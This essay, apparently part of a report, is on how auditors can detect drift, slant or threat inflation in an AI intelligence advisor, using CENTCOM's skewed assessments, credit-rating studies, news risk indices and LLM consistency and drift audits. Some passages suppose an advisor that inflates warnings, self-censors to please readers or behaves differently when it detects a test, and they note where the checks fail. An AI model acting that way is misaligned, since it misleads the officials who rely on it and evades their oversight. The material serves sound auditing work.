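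The survey was voluntary and people could take it more than once. Only about one in nine of the intelligence staff responded, and the unhappiest may have been the most likely to do so. But the inspectors heard much the same in interviews. Of the 82 analysts they interviewed, 40 believed that leaders had imposed a narrative or demanded more proof or more sources for unwelcome findings. The inspectors had not asked 34 of the 82 about proof or sources. Of the 48 who were asked all the questions, 27 (56 percent) saw a slant of some kind.

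The inspectors blamed much of this on poor communication. Leaders often edited reports at night, after the analysts had gone home, and rarely explained the changes. An analyst who found a softer verb in the morning could easily suspect a deliberate slant, and would probably remember it longer than ten harmless corrections. This explanation is plausible, but the analysts had seen far more reports than the inspectors sampled, and they knew what they had decided not to write.

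The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016), made up of three Republican congressmen, compared Central Command's assessments with those of other intelligence agencies during four campaigns in Iraq in 2014 and 2015. It found that the command's assessments were consistently more positive than the other agencies' and typically more optimistic than events warranted. Some critics had charged that the White House tried to manipulate intelligence, but the report did not suggest this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016).

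The task force also compared reports within the command and found that those written for the command's senior leaders were generally rosier than similar ones the commander was unlikely to see. This is a clever test because both sets of reports came from the same organisation and presumably drew on much the same evidence. But the Pentagon handed over only some of the documents the task force wanted, and the public report gives no counts or sampling method, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or whether the available documents were typical.

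The inspectors asked senior officials for their impressions of how Central Command's assessments compared with those of other agencies, but never made a systematic comparison. Some officials saw no real difference. The Joint Staff's director of intelligence thought Central Command was more positive about the campaign than he was after reading the same sources. Another official, who worked with the forces fighting ISIL, called most of the command's assessments feasible but placed them on the "most aspirational side of the spectrum."

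That description is relevant to auditing an AI advisor because each judgment could pass Kaufmann's plausibility test while nearly all of them fell at the same end of the reasonable range. To detect this pattern, an auditor would have to compare many pairs of assessments and count how often the command's was more hopeful, and nobody published such a count.

The two investigations conflict less than they seem to. The inspectors measured what changed between the first draft and the final text, while the task force compared final texts with the work of other agencies. If the optimism arose before anyone wrote a draft, both findings could be correct.

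Another explanation from Central Command's leaders was that they saw reports from troops in the field that other agencies did not. But nobody the task force interviewed could recall a case in which those reports had led to a more pessimistic assessment. The command's intelligence was probably somewhat more optimistic than other agencies', but it is still unclear whether its extra information justified this.

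### What an AI advisor should keep on file

Before the inspectors arrived, staff who assembled the daily reports had deleted draft folders from August, September and October 2014 because the disk was full, and backups lasted 60 days at most. Most of the drafts seem to have survived in other folders or as email attachments. Senior officials' email was better protected, because the system automatically copied every message and kept the copies for at least seven years, and the officials could not delete them. An AI advisor's records need the same protection, so that neither the advisor nor the office that uses it can change or delete them.

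The archive should contain every version of each brief. For each change, it should record the time, the name of the person or model that made it, and a reason written when the change was made. A model's stated reason may not be the true one, but an auditor can check whether the advisor applies it evenly. For example, an advisor that drops reassuring reports as out of date after a month should drop alarming ones at the same age.

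The agency should also keep a dated copy of everything the advisor had read, including the reports it left out. With that record, the inspectors could have counted the added paragraphs. A paragraph added on Tuesday is probably news if its source arrived on Monday night, but if the source had been on file for a month, the advisor's judgment has changed, either on its own or because someone altered it.

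Central Command's analysts normally filled in a worksheet before writing, setting out their argument, evidence and sources, but during the crisis they didn't have time. An AI advisor could complete one even in a crisis, so an agency could require a worksheet for every brief.

Detecting self-censorship requires a different kind of record. An AI advisor might learn from its readers' corrections and ratings what they don't want to hear, so the agency should save all this feedback, the advisor's instructions, and old versions of the model. An auditor could then give the same evidence to a version from before the corrections and see whether its first draft differs.

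## How can an auditor tell inflated warnings from a more dangerous world?

Central Command's leaders explained their optimism by citing field reports that other agencies had not seen. An agency whose AI advisor kept raising its threat scores could more simply argue that the rival had become more dangerous. An auditor can't test that argument by studying the scores alone, because an honest advisor and an inflating one could produce the same numbers.

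### One set of scores, two explanations

A threat score is the sum of three parts:

score = level the evidence warrants + the advisor's drift + noise

Noise, the small ups and downs that come from wording or chance, mostly averages out over many briefs, but the other two parts don't. The auditor sees only the total and can't tell from it how much each part contributes, which statisticians call an identification problem. In the invented example below, an advisor scores a rival from 0 to 100, and two opposite explanations fit its half-yearly averages perfectly.

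| Half-year | Score | Noise | Dangerous rival: warranted level | Dangerous rival: drift | Drifting advisor: warranted level | Drifting advisor: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +1 | 25 | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 29 | −1 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 36 | +1 | 35 | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| 5 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A mixed explanation, in which 12 of the 20 points come from the rival and 8 from the advisor, fits just as well. Weekly scores, even ten more years of them, would not help.

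The auditor needs evidence besides the scores. Suppose the main evidence is the number of missile exercises the rival holds each half-year, and that in earlier years, when the auditor had good reason to trust the advisor, each extra exercise went with a 2.5-point rise in the score. If the count has since risen from 8 to 16, the exercises account for the whole 20-point rise in the score. If it has risen only to 10, they account for 5 points and leave 15 unexplained.

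A regression does this with many kinds of evidence at once. These measures are called controls, and the auditor treats whatever they leave unexplained as the estimate of drift. But the unexplained part also includes any real danger the controls miss. If the rival held only two more exercises but began moving real warheads during them, the auditor could mistake 15 points of justified alarm for drift.

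### A long argument about credit ratings

Economists have studied a similar problem in credit ratings for decades. Agencies such as Standard & Poor's grade companies by how likely they are to default on their debts, using a scale of 21 grades from AAA down to C, where each step is called a notch. Between 1985 and 2009, the average grade Standard & Poor's gave American companies, excluding banks and utilities, fell 2.65 notches, from about BBB to about BB+. Either the companies had become riskier or the agency had become stricter.

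Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo (2011), in *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?*, tried to separate harsher grading from riskier companies. Their regression predicted each company's credit grade from its debts, profits, size, cash, share-price risk and several other characteristics, with an extra term for each year to capture any shift in grades that those characteristics don't explain. This unexplained shift had lowered grades by about 1 notch by 1995, 2 by 2001 and 3.12 by 2009, so a company graded AAA in 1985 would have received only AA- in 2009 with the same characteristics.

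That is more than the raw fall of 2.65 notches, which suggests that the companies' finances had, if anything, improved slightly while their grades got worse. It is also about an eighth of a notch a year, which would be very hard to notice from one year's grades to the next.

The trend appeared both among companies that had been in the data since 1985 and among those that joined later, and it remained when the economists compared each company only with itself over time. They could not fully rule out that the agency had started to rely more on information that doesn't appear in company accounts. But their model explained about 80 percent of the variation in grades throughout the period, and to explain the trend, the new information would have had to be mostly bad news.

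London Business School's *Have credit rating agencies become too lenient* describes how researchers built a model of credit ratings from 1985 to 1996 and used it to predict the ratings from 1997 to 2009. By 2009 the actual ratings were 1.8 or 2.4 notches worse than predicted, depending on the version of the model. An auditor could fit a similar model to an AI advisor's early scores and the evidence behind them, then measure how far the advisor's later scores exceed the predictions.

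If the stricter grades had reflected greater danger, companies with a given grade should have kept defaulting about as often as before. This test was inconclusive in the 2011 draft because booms and recessions caused most of the variation in defaults. For the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, Baghai and colleagues used grades from another agency, Moody's, and found that defaults had declined significantly among both safer and riskier companies. They concluded that the extra strictness was not fully warranted.

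Ten years later, Krystyniak and Staneva (2024), in *The myth of tightening credit rating standards*, found little evidence of any tightening. They traced most of the apparent trend to two control variables, a company's market value and its share volatility. When they measured each company's risk relative to the average company in the economy, their model explained the grades better and the trend largely disappeared.

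Share prices tend to rise over the decades, so a model that treats a high market value as a sign of safety will predict better and better grades for all companies. If the rating agency is ranking companies against each other, the grades won't improve, and the model will wrongly indicate that the agency has become stricter.

But the re-analysis doesn't settle the matter, because Baghai and colleagues had found much the same trend in a version of their model with no stock-market measures. The fall in defaults doesn't settle it either. If the agency was rating companies relative to one another while the whole economy became safer, companies in every grade would default less often without any change in standards.

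The direction of the drift can depend on the controls. Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found that between 1985 and 2002 standards tightened for safer companies but loosened for riskier ones. Baghai and colleagues got similar results for the riskier companies, but when they compared each company only with itself, standards appeared to tighten from 1986 onward.

These economists had published accounts and 25 years of grades for many companies, and they still disagree about whether a three-notch drift happened. An auditor of an AI advisor may have only one rival to study, and rivals don't publish their intentions. A single estimate of drift would therefore mean little. The auditor should repeat the calculation with several reasonable sets of controls and report the whole range, even if it runs from almost nothing to most of the rise.

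An agency can prevent part of the dispute by deciding in advance whether its scores are absolute or relative. A 5 percent chance of a nuclear alert is an absolute claim, while "elevated" implies a comparison, perhaps with last year or with other rivals. An advisor could change that comparison even if the evidence stayed the same.

Research on other markets also suggests that assessors can drift toward caution for ordinary reasons. Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, found that credit rating agencies graded more strictly across 27 developed markets as they gained market share. According to *Regulating rating agencies* (2022), the agencies became more cautious after the European Union began regulating them, and gave more false warnings without becoming more accurate. An audit that penalised an AI advisor only for missing threats could easily have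 the same effect.

### What could serve as controls for a foreign threat?

The auditor needs records that the advisor did not write or influence. Records of force movements probably reflect the danger most directly. Satellite images can show how many missile launchers are outside their bases or how many bombers are on a runway. But a rival can hide its forces or make them look larger, as the Soviets did with their ten bombers in 1955, and a military exercise can look very much like preparation for an attack until it ends.

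Counts of incidents, such as close encounters between aircraft, depend on what both sides do. If the advisor's own government doubles its patrols, there will probably be more encounters even if the rival behaves as before. The government may also start recording minor encounters that it used to ignore.

Figures for military spending are easier to get. The Global Peace Index, which ranks 163 countries, recorded a 5.8 percent rise in military spending worldwide in 2025, its largest annual increase so far. More conflicts are active than at any time since 1945, according to HotNews.ro's *Cele mai pașnice și mai puțin pașnice țări*, a report on the index's 2026 edition. If an advisor's threat scores had stayed flat through these years, that would need explaining too.

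But an auditor can learn little about one rival from worldwide totals, and a country's spending is a better guide to what it will be able to do in five years than to what it intends this month. Lower spending may not even mean less danger. In the KGB's computer model, Soviet weakness was the danger, and a rival that is falling behind may be more tempted to strike early.

News coverage provides a more frequent measure. In *Measuring Geopolitical Risk*, Caldara and Iacoviello (2022) introduced an index based on the share of articles in ten newspapers that use certain combinations of words about war, terrorism and international tension. The index starts in 1985, a version with three newspapers goes back to 1900, and 44 countries have separate indices. They were still updating it in September 2026. They changed the search terms in 2021 and sometimes revise recent figures, so an auditor should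 save a dated copy.

The index reached 350 in weekly data during the 2026 war with Iran, on a scale where 100 is the average for 1985 to 2019. Ruiz, in *Iran war among the biggest geopolitical shocks in 50 years*, counts only four other times in half a century when it exceeded that level: the two Gulf wars, the September 11 attacks and the Russian invasion of Ukraine. The consultancy Kroll (2026) put its own new index at 70.9 on November 9, against a historical median of 50, but that index also includes energy prices and market volatility.

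Other measures of danger can give different results. Hoffman (2026), in *Where are all the stock-market bears?*, noted in January that Caldara and Iacoviello's index had doubled since the previous spring, while American share prices had risen by about 40 percent. An auditor who took share prices as the control would have seen no sign of growing danger. Investors may not care about a crisis unless it affects growth or inflation, as a Deutsche Bank analyst argued at the time.

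### How a news index can mislead

Counting words misses articles that describe a danger in other terms. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (Carlson and Dell, 2025) compared the index with a sample of labelled articles and found that it substantially understated geopolitical risk. A constant understatement would do little harm to an audit, because the auditor is interested in changes. But if journalists gradually adopted new words for threats, the index would increasingly understate the danger, and an honest advisor would seem to be inflating it.

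The choice of newspapers also matters. Six of the ten are American, three are British and one is Canadian, and Caldara and Iacoviello say that their country indices reflect an American perspective. In *Geopolitical Risk in the Euro Area*, Bondarenko, Kang and colleagues (2025) report that Finland's index spiked in 2018 because Presidents Trump and Putin held a summit in Helsinki, which put Finland in no greater danger.

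Bondarenko and colleagues built their own index from newspapers in Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. It moved much like the original through the 2000s and 2010s, but stayed much higher after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Suppose an AI advisor's scores for Russia had also jumped in 2022 and stayed high. Most of the rise would look warranted if the auditor used the European index as the control, but much of it could look like drift if the auditor used the original. As with the credit ratings, the verdict would depend on which control the auditor chose, and either is easy to defend.

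A deeper problem is that newspapers report what officials tell them. SUERF's *Assessing structural geopolitical risk* points out that existing indices mostly measure events, uncertainty or perceptions rather than the underlying conditions that make conflict likely. If officials read inflated briefs and then speak to reporters, the inflation gets into the news and raises the index. The auditor would then mistake part of the drift for real danger and subtract it. Banco de España's *General and Bilateral Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Indices for 34 Economies* provides national news indices that could help a little, since reporters in a third country are less likely to depend on the same officials.

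Researchers can now measure geopolitical risk in the news by having a language model read the articles instead of counting words. Iacoviello and Tong (2026), in *The AI-GPR Index*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score 4.6 million articles from three American newspapers between 1960 and 2025. Each article received a score from 0 to 1 for how much geopolitical risk it described, and the scoring cost about $450. The resulting index has a correlation of 0.69 with a word-count index from the same newspapers. Compared with the word-count index, it is higher during the Bosnian War, for example, and falls faster after the start of the Iraq War.

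Iacoviello and Tong also scored 1,050 articles themselves. Their average score was 0.101 and the model's was 0.132, about 30 percent higher. They consider this a mild bias and note that the correlation between human and model scores stayed between 0.78 and 0.85 in every decade. This suggests the model ranks articles well but doesn't rule out drift. If the model had overstated risk slightly in the 1960s and heavily in the 2020s, the correlations could have been the same. An auditor would want the average gap between human and model scores for each decade.

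Changing the index's model partway through would also be risky. On the same 1,050 articles, GPT-4o classified 26 percent as containing some geopolitical risk, and GPT-5 classified 33 percent that way. Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore raise the index by about a quarter on this measure, even if the news hadn't changed. If the index and the AI advisor ran on related models, they might also share a bias that comparing them would not reveal.

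For an advisor that covers a single rival, the detail in this work may be its most useful part. Iacoviello and Tong produced monthly figures for 120 pairs of countries, showing which country took hostile action and which was the target. Unlike a worldwide index, the figures for pairs that include the rival would not rise because of a war in which the rival took no part. *The AI-GPR Index* also breaks events down by type, including nuclear threats.

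### Warnings that make themselves true

If an inflated warning provoked the rival, the danger described in later briefs would be partly real. How much of it was real would depend on how strongly each side reacted, so an auditor would struggle to separate inflation from real danger even with perfect records of the rival's behaviour.

Suppose an advisor inflates every score by 10 points, and each point of extra alarm in one brief adds half a point of real danger by the next. The first 10 points create 5 points of real danger, so the second score is 15 points higher than it would have been without inflation. Those 15 points create 7.5 points of danger, so the third score is 17.5 points higher. The excess levels off at 20 points, with 10 from inflation and 10 from the danger it caused. If each point of alarm added a full point of danger, the score would keep climbing until something else stopped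 it.

With perfect controls, the auditor would find a drift of 10 points, which correctly measures the advisor's slant but is only half of the damage. An auditor who looked only at later events might even credit the advisor with foresight, since the rival did become more aggressive. The figure of one-half is invented, and the real effect probably varies a lot across rivals and crises.

A harsh credit rating also seems to change what it assesses, but by making the company safer rather than riskier. Baghai and colleagues found that companies rated one notch lower than they would have been under the old standards issued about 8 percent less debt than average, held more cash and grew more slowly. A company that borrows less is less likely to default, so the harsh rating becomes even less accurate. A nuclear rival might also respond to pressure with caution, but governments should not count on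 it.

An accurate warning can also look inflated in hindsight. If an advisor correctly reports preparations for an attack and the government's response deters it, the record will show a warning but no attack. Later events can therefore mislead an auditor in both directions.

The order of events can help. The auditor can keep a dated log of what both governments did and concentrate on the briefs written before anyone had reacted to the higher scores. If the score rose while the rival's behaviour was unchanged, and the rival began its build-up only after the advisor's own side made new deployments, the warnings may plausibly have been self-fulfilling. This isn't proof, since the rival may have planned the build-up all along and the advisor may have had good evidence of the plan. The figures for pairs of countries could supply part of the log, but they come from American newspapers, which may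 be slow to describe the United States as the instigator.

### Raters whose standards move

An auditor will often need people to read and score the briefs, and their idea of a threat can change as they work. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers a long series of faces. As threatening faces gradually became rare, the volunteers began to see neutral faces as threatening. People also began to call purple dots blue when blue dots became rare, and to reject harmless research proposals when unethical ones became rare. The effect occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and paid them to resist it.

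Older research had found the opposite. In simulated baggage screening, people missed guns and knives much more often when the share of bags with weapons fell from 50 percent to 2 percent. Lyu, Levari and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on whether people were told if they had been right, and tested this in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021). Their analysis covered 51 online volunteers, who each judged 600 dots with feedback and 600 without. Half of the first 200 dots in each set came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the rest did.

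Once blue dots had become rare, the volunteers called more of the ambiguous dots blue if they got no feedback and fewer if they did. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice how often they are answering "no" and compensate, while people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become stricter. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results. Volunteers in that experiment who had the feedback round first did not widen their standard afterwards, so some of the strictness seems to last.

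People who rate briefs about nuclear threats get almost no feedback, because they rarely learn whether an exercise was cover for something worse. If a rival calmed down and alarming briefs became rare, raters might start to score mild ones as alarming, and the auditor would blame the advisor for the raters' drift. It would be worse if an inflating advisor made alarming briefs common, because raters might come to see them as ordinary and score them lower, which would hide the advisor's drift. Both predictions are guesses, because Lyu and colleagues tested only targets that became rarer, and judging coloured dots is very different from judging intelligence briefs.

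An auditor can easily remove the dates and give the raters briefs from every year in random order. The raters' standards may still shift as they work, but the shift will no longer follow the order in which the briefs were written. Telling raters to be consistent probably won't be enough, since neither warnings nor money prevented the shift in the experiments. The auditor could also have a language model score each brief with no memory of the others. When Iacoviello and Tong ran GPT-4o-mini on their articles a second time, it gave 98 percent of them the same score. An auditor would have to use the same version of the model for the whole series.

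## What can comparison with the advisor's own past show?

An auditor can give today's AI advisor the evidence behind an old brief and compare its new answer with the one on record. Because the evidence is the same both times, the threat level it warrants should be the same too, and the auditor doesn't need outside controls to estimate that level. Economists who study credit ratings can't make a similar comparison, because they can't ask the analysts of 1985 to grade a company from 2009.

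An auditor can also check whether the advisor's probabilities are consistent with each other, and whether words such as "likely" keep their meaning from year to year. These checks don't require knowing what the rival is really planning, so they can't show whether the advisor was right to begin with.

### Testing the advisor on old files

A fixed case file is a set of evidence that the agency keeps unchanged so that the advisor can assess it again. To make one, the auditor copies everything the advisor had read when it wrote a brief, then removes the dates and the advisor's answer. Every few months, the current advisor assesses a batch of these files in random order, each in a separate session so that one answer can't influence the next. It assesses each file several times because a model's answers to the same question often vary slightly. The auditor then subtracts the old scores from the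 new ones.

In the earlier example, an advisor's score for a rival rose from 20 to 40, and the scores alone couldn't show why. Suppose the auditor gives the advisor the file from the first half-year again. If the new score is still about 20, the advisor reads that evidence as it did before, and the rise probably came from new evidence. If the new score is 40, the whole rise could be drift. A score of 28 would suggest that 8 of the 20 points came from drift.

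American school testing uses the same method on exam markers. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), run by the federal statistics centre NCES, gives its current markers answers from an earlier assessment and compares their scores with the original ones. In 2020, for example, markers re-scored reading answers that nine-year-olds had written in 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. NCES expects new markers to match the old scores almost as often as the old markers matched each other. The two rates should be within 8 percent on questions with two or three score levels and within 10 percent on those with four to six.

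An auditor looking for threat inflation would need to know the direction of disagreements as well as the agreement rate. Suppose the old markers agreed with each other on 90 papers out of 100, and the new markers agree with the old scores on 83. That is within the tolerance, but if 16 of the 17 disagreements are upward, the new markers are almost certainly more generous.

The choice of old files can also create a false drift. If the auditor picks last year's 50 most alarming briefs, some of them will have scored high partly by chance, so their scores will tend to fall when the advisor assesses the same files again, even if it hasn't changed. That fall could hide real inflation. A sample of mostly calm briefs would tend to score higher the second time, which would make an honest advisor look alarmist.

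*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every answer is equally likely to get a 1 or a 2 on the second marking, whatever it got on the first. Changing only the mix of first scores can make the same markers look unchanged, stricter or more lenient. If 90 answers first got one score and 10 got the other, the average appears to move by 0.4 points, which would count as overwhelming evidence of drift under the usual statistical test. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) had already shown that agreement rates can mislead in the same way, and that the problem also affects automated scoring.

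The simplest remedy is a random sample of old briefs. Donoghue and Sgammato offer another for auditors who want extra files of a rare kind. Markers score some exam papers twice in the first year. When papers are rescored later, the auditor checks, for each original score, whether the new scores differ from the originals by more than the first-year second scores did. In their simulations, this kept the average false-alarm rate at about 2 percent or less, however they chose the papers. An agency could do the same with little extra work by having the advisor assess each file twice on the day it enters the archive.

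Some evidence suggests that gradual drift can be measured. For *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, Uto (2022) had 15 people mark 134 essays over four days, and told one to become steadily harsher and another steadily kinder. A statistical model recovered both trends from the scores. But the harsher marker's severity rose by about one and a half times the typical spread in essay quality, and the model could compare each marker with others who had read the same essays. A drift of a few points over two years would be much harder to measure.

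### What an old file can hide

An advisor may recognise a famous crisis even with the dates removed, and may also know how it ended. It would then tend to give lower scores to crises that ended peacefully, which could hide an upward drift, and higher scores to those that ended in an attack. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, warn that it is hard to test a model on past questions without knowing exactly what was in its training data.

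If the advisor's scores have risen even for past crises that ended peacefully, hindsight is unlikely to explain the increase. Files that never became public are safer to test with, as long as the agency keeps them and the advisor's earlier answers out of later training. The advisor may still treat an old file differently from a live question if it detects signs of a test.

A higher score on an old file isn't always inflation either. Suppose a defector has since revealed that the rival used its exercises as cover for real preparations. That information would justify scoring the old evidence higher. The auditor should check whether scores have risen only for that rival or for unrelated countries as well.

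Some drift arises outside the model, for example when the advisor uses its own earlier briefs as background. Rerunning an old file without that background would not reveal the drift. The auditor can therefore run each file twice, once with the original evidence and instructions and once with the advisor's current instructions and background notes added. If only the second score has risen, the notes or the instructions are the likely source. This test would still miss a slant that appears only in a new crisis unlike anything in the archive.

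An advisor that overstated every threat by 20 points on its first day, and still does, would show no change at all.

### Do the advisor's probabilities fit together?

Some errors are visible without any old answers, because probabilities have to obey rules. Paleka and colleagues tested AI forecasters against ten of these rules. The table gives five, where P(A) is the probability the advisor gives to event A.

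| What the auditor asks about | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | If a nuclear alert has a 30% chance, no alert has a 70% chance |
| An event that always brings another with it | P(A) ≤ P(B) | If every alert involves moving warheads, an alert can't be likelier than warheads moving |
| The same question in other words | P(A) = P(A reworded) | "Will the rival declare an alert?" and "Will there be an alert?" |
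| Two events together | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A) | With a 30% chance of an alert, and a 10% chance of a clash if there is one, the chance of both is 3% |
| An event with and without some new evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | The chance of an alert, with and without a large exercise |

Suppose the auditor asks the advisor, in separate sessions, for the chance of an alert this year and the chance of no alert. The advisor answers 30 percent and 80 percent, which add up to 110 percent. If it had to bet at those odds, it would pay 30 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if there is an alert, and 80 cents for one worth a dollar if there isn't. Anyone could sell it both tickets for $1.10, pay out exactly one dollar either way, and keep 10 cents.

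Paleka and colleagues use a refined version of this bet to measure how serious a violation is. If p is the probability of the event and q the probability of its opposite, the size of the violation is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

When p and q add up to 1, V is zero. In the example, the two square roots are about 0.245 and 0.748, so V is about 0.013. They count a V of 0.01 or more as a failure, so the advisor fails. The measure is stricter for rare events, which suits nuclear questions. An advisor that put the chance of an alert at 5 percent and the chance of no alert at 99 percent would also fail, although the two add up to only 104 percent.

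OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the check on opposites for 58 percent of the questions taken from forecasting websites. The failure rate was 56 percent for reworded questions and 27 percent for cases where one event implied another. Current models are far more capable, so these rates are a poor guide to them.

A careless advisor will break the rules in both directions, so an auditor looking for inflation should track the direction of the errors. Suppose the advisor gives a large exercise a 50 percent chance and puts the chance of an alert at 20 percent if the exercise takes place and 10 percent if it doesn't. By the last rule in the table, the overall chance of an alert must be 15 percent. If the brief opens with 30 percent, its main judgment is 15 percentage points higher than the advisor's own answers support. An auditor can calculate this gap every month and see whether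 it grows.

By the same rule, if an exercise is a reason to raise the estimate, the absence of one must be a reason to lower it. An advisor breaks this rule if it treats exercises as preparation and quiet months as concealment, and raises its estimate either way. An honest advisor also can't expect its estimate of the chance of an attack by a fixed date to keep rising, because if it did, it should already have raised the estimate. A single rising series proves little, since bad news sometimes comes in runs, but a steady rise on many unrelated questions at once would be suspicious.

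These consistency checks can't detect an advisor whose estimates are wrong but agree with one another. A 30 percent chance of an alert and a 70 percent chance of none add up to 100 percent even if the true chance of an alert is 5 percent. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answered 50 percent to everything would pass several of their checks. When they adjusted a small model's forecasts to make them more consistent, accuracy did not reliably improve.

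Some checks still predicted accuracy much better than others. On the questions from forecasting websites, models that handled conditional probabilities more consistently were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.92. On questions made from news articles, models that were more consistent about opposites, the simplest check, were slightly less accurate. Passing only that check is therefore little evidence that an advisor is accurate.

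### Does "likely" still mean the same thing?

An advisor can keep its probabilities steady while its wording grows stronger. To check for this, the auditor can collect every sentence in which the advisor used a word such as "likely" and also gave a probability. Suppose the average probability given with "likely" was 70 percent in the first year and 55 percent in the second. The advisor's wording has become more alarming, because it now calls less probable threats "likely." For "imminent," the auditor can compare time limits, such as whether the advisor used the word for attacks expected within days or within three months.

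Comparing the advisor's words with the numbers beside them will find nothing if both have become more alarming at the same pace, because "likely" will still appear beside 70 percent. Many sentences also contain no number. For those, the auditor can return to the fixed case files and see which word the advisor now chooses for evidence it used to call a "possible" sign of attack. The auditor will need many examples, because o1-mini's failures on reworded questions suggest that small differences in phrasing can change an estimate by themselves.

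A broader method compares whole answers. Kröger and Barkett (2025) designed one in *Don't Change My View* to detect whether a company has started steering its chatbot toward an ideology. They ask the model a few open questions, keep several answers to each as a baseline, and ask again later. They use software to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how similar the average new answer is to the average old one. To see how large a difference chance alone would produce, they shuffle the old and new answers to each question many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, they report a change.

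They tested this by changing the models' system prompts, the standing instructions that users don't see. With GPT-4o, they detected 73 of 77 religious slants, with one false alarm among 23 unchanged pairs. In a harder test, they told GPT-4o to believe a conspiracy theory but never mention it, and asked only general political questions. They detected all 62 slants, with one false alarm among 38 unchanged pairs. In a similar test using the system prompt of Grok 4, xAI's chatbot, they detected all 37 changes, with no false alarms among 13 unchanged pairs.

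These results are encouraging because the slants were partly hidden. But each change happened all at once rather than gradually. The method also flags any difference, including a harmless change of style, so someone still has to read the answers and decide whether they have become more alarming. An auditor who compares each month with the month before could miss slow drift because each change is small, whereas comparing with the first month lets the changes add up. Weekly tests at the 5 percent level would produce two or three false alarms a year, so a long-running audit needs a stricter threshold.

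### Models in service do change

The most detailed evidence so far comes from an audit of hiring-style bias rather than threat assessment. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in a startup, and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 calls in all.

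Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later, in a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much certain details about the founder changed the amount the model invested.

| Detail about the founder | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
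| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

The overall pattern of bias probably shifted during the year. If nothing had changed, the nine effects that Facchini measured would have differed this much only about 0.5 percent of the time. However, no single effect passed the strictest test for a change over the year. Over the five weeks from September to October 2026, no effect changed detectably.

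The strict test is demanding because it treats the 36 founder names as the sample, not the 5,400 answers in each run. The same applies to case files. An auditor who runs 12 files a thousand times each will know precisely how the advisor scores those 12, but will have only 12 cases to judge how it treats threats in general.

When Facchini tested the successors of the four original models, all still favoured founders from elite universities, but the size and form of the bias had changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave the elite founders it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by two thirds. An AI advisor could change in the same way, for example by stating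 lower probabilities of attack while mentioning attacks far more often.

Ordinary instability can look like drift as well. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the preference for elite founders fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in five weeks, but it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. An auditor who had tested the model only once on each date might have reported a trend.

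Larger changes are common when a developer releases a new generation. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 180 evaluations of truthfulness, fairness and safety on four families of open models, covering three generations of each. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points between generations, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance, and almost half of the changes were for the worse. On one truthfulness test, the score of Alibaba's Qwen rose from 42.5 to 51.3 percent and then fell to 24.7. These were small models, so the figures may not apply to the models an intelligence agency would use, but an agency that upgrades its advisor should assume that its old audit no longer holds.

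Few studies of this kind report the smallest change they could have detected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews several and notes that none does, including one that found ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed within two months. Facchini, however, reports that if every answer is treated as independent, the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.10 standard deviations in the preference for elite founders, and of 0.16 to 0.17 for the founder's origin. An auditor who reports "no drift" should give a similar number, because the finding means little without it.

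The model that scores the briefs can change too. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o as a judge. The effect under study was strong on average across eight runs in May 2026 and exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same version name and procedure. The paper attributes the difference to an unannounced update. This single case suggests that an auditor should have the judge re-score some old briefs before attributing a change in scores to the advisor.

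### What to record with every brief

Facchini could show that the 2025 and 2026 prompts were identical, character for character, because the program had saved them. But the program had not saved the name of the model that actually answered in 2025, so nobody can now establish why GPT-4.1's results changed. An agency can avoid this problem by adding four details to the archive of drafts, sources and instructions described earlier.

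- The version, meaning the model name the agency requested, the name the provider returned, any technical fingerprint that came with it, and settings such as how long the model may reason.
- A hash of the full prompt. This is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.
- The order in which the advisor received the documents it retrieved, so that an auditor can rebuild the case file exactly.
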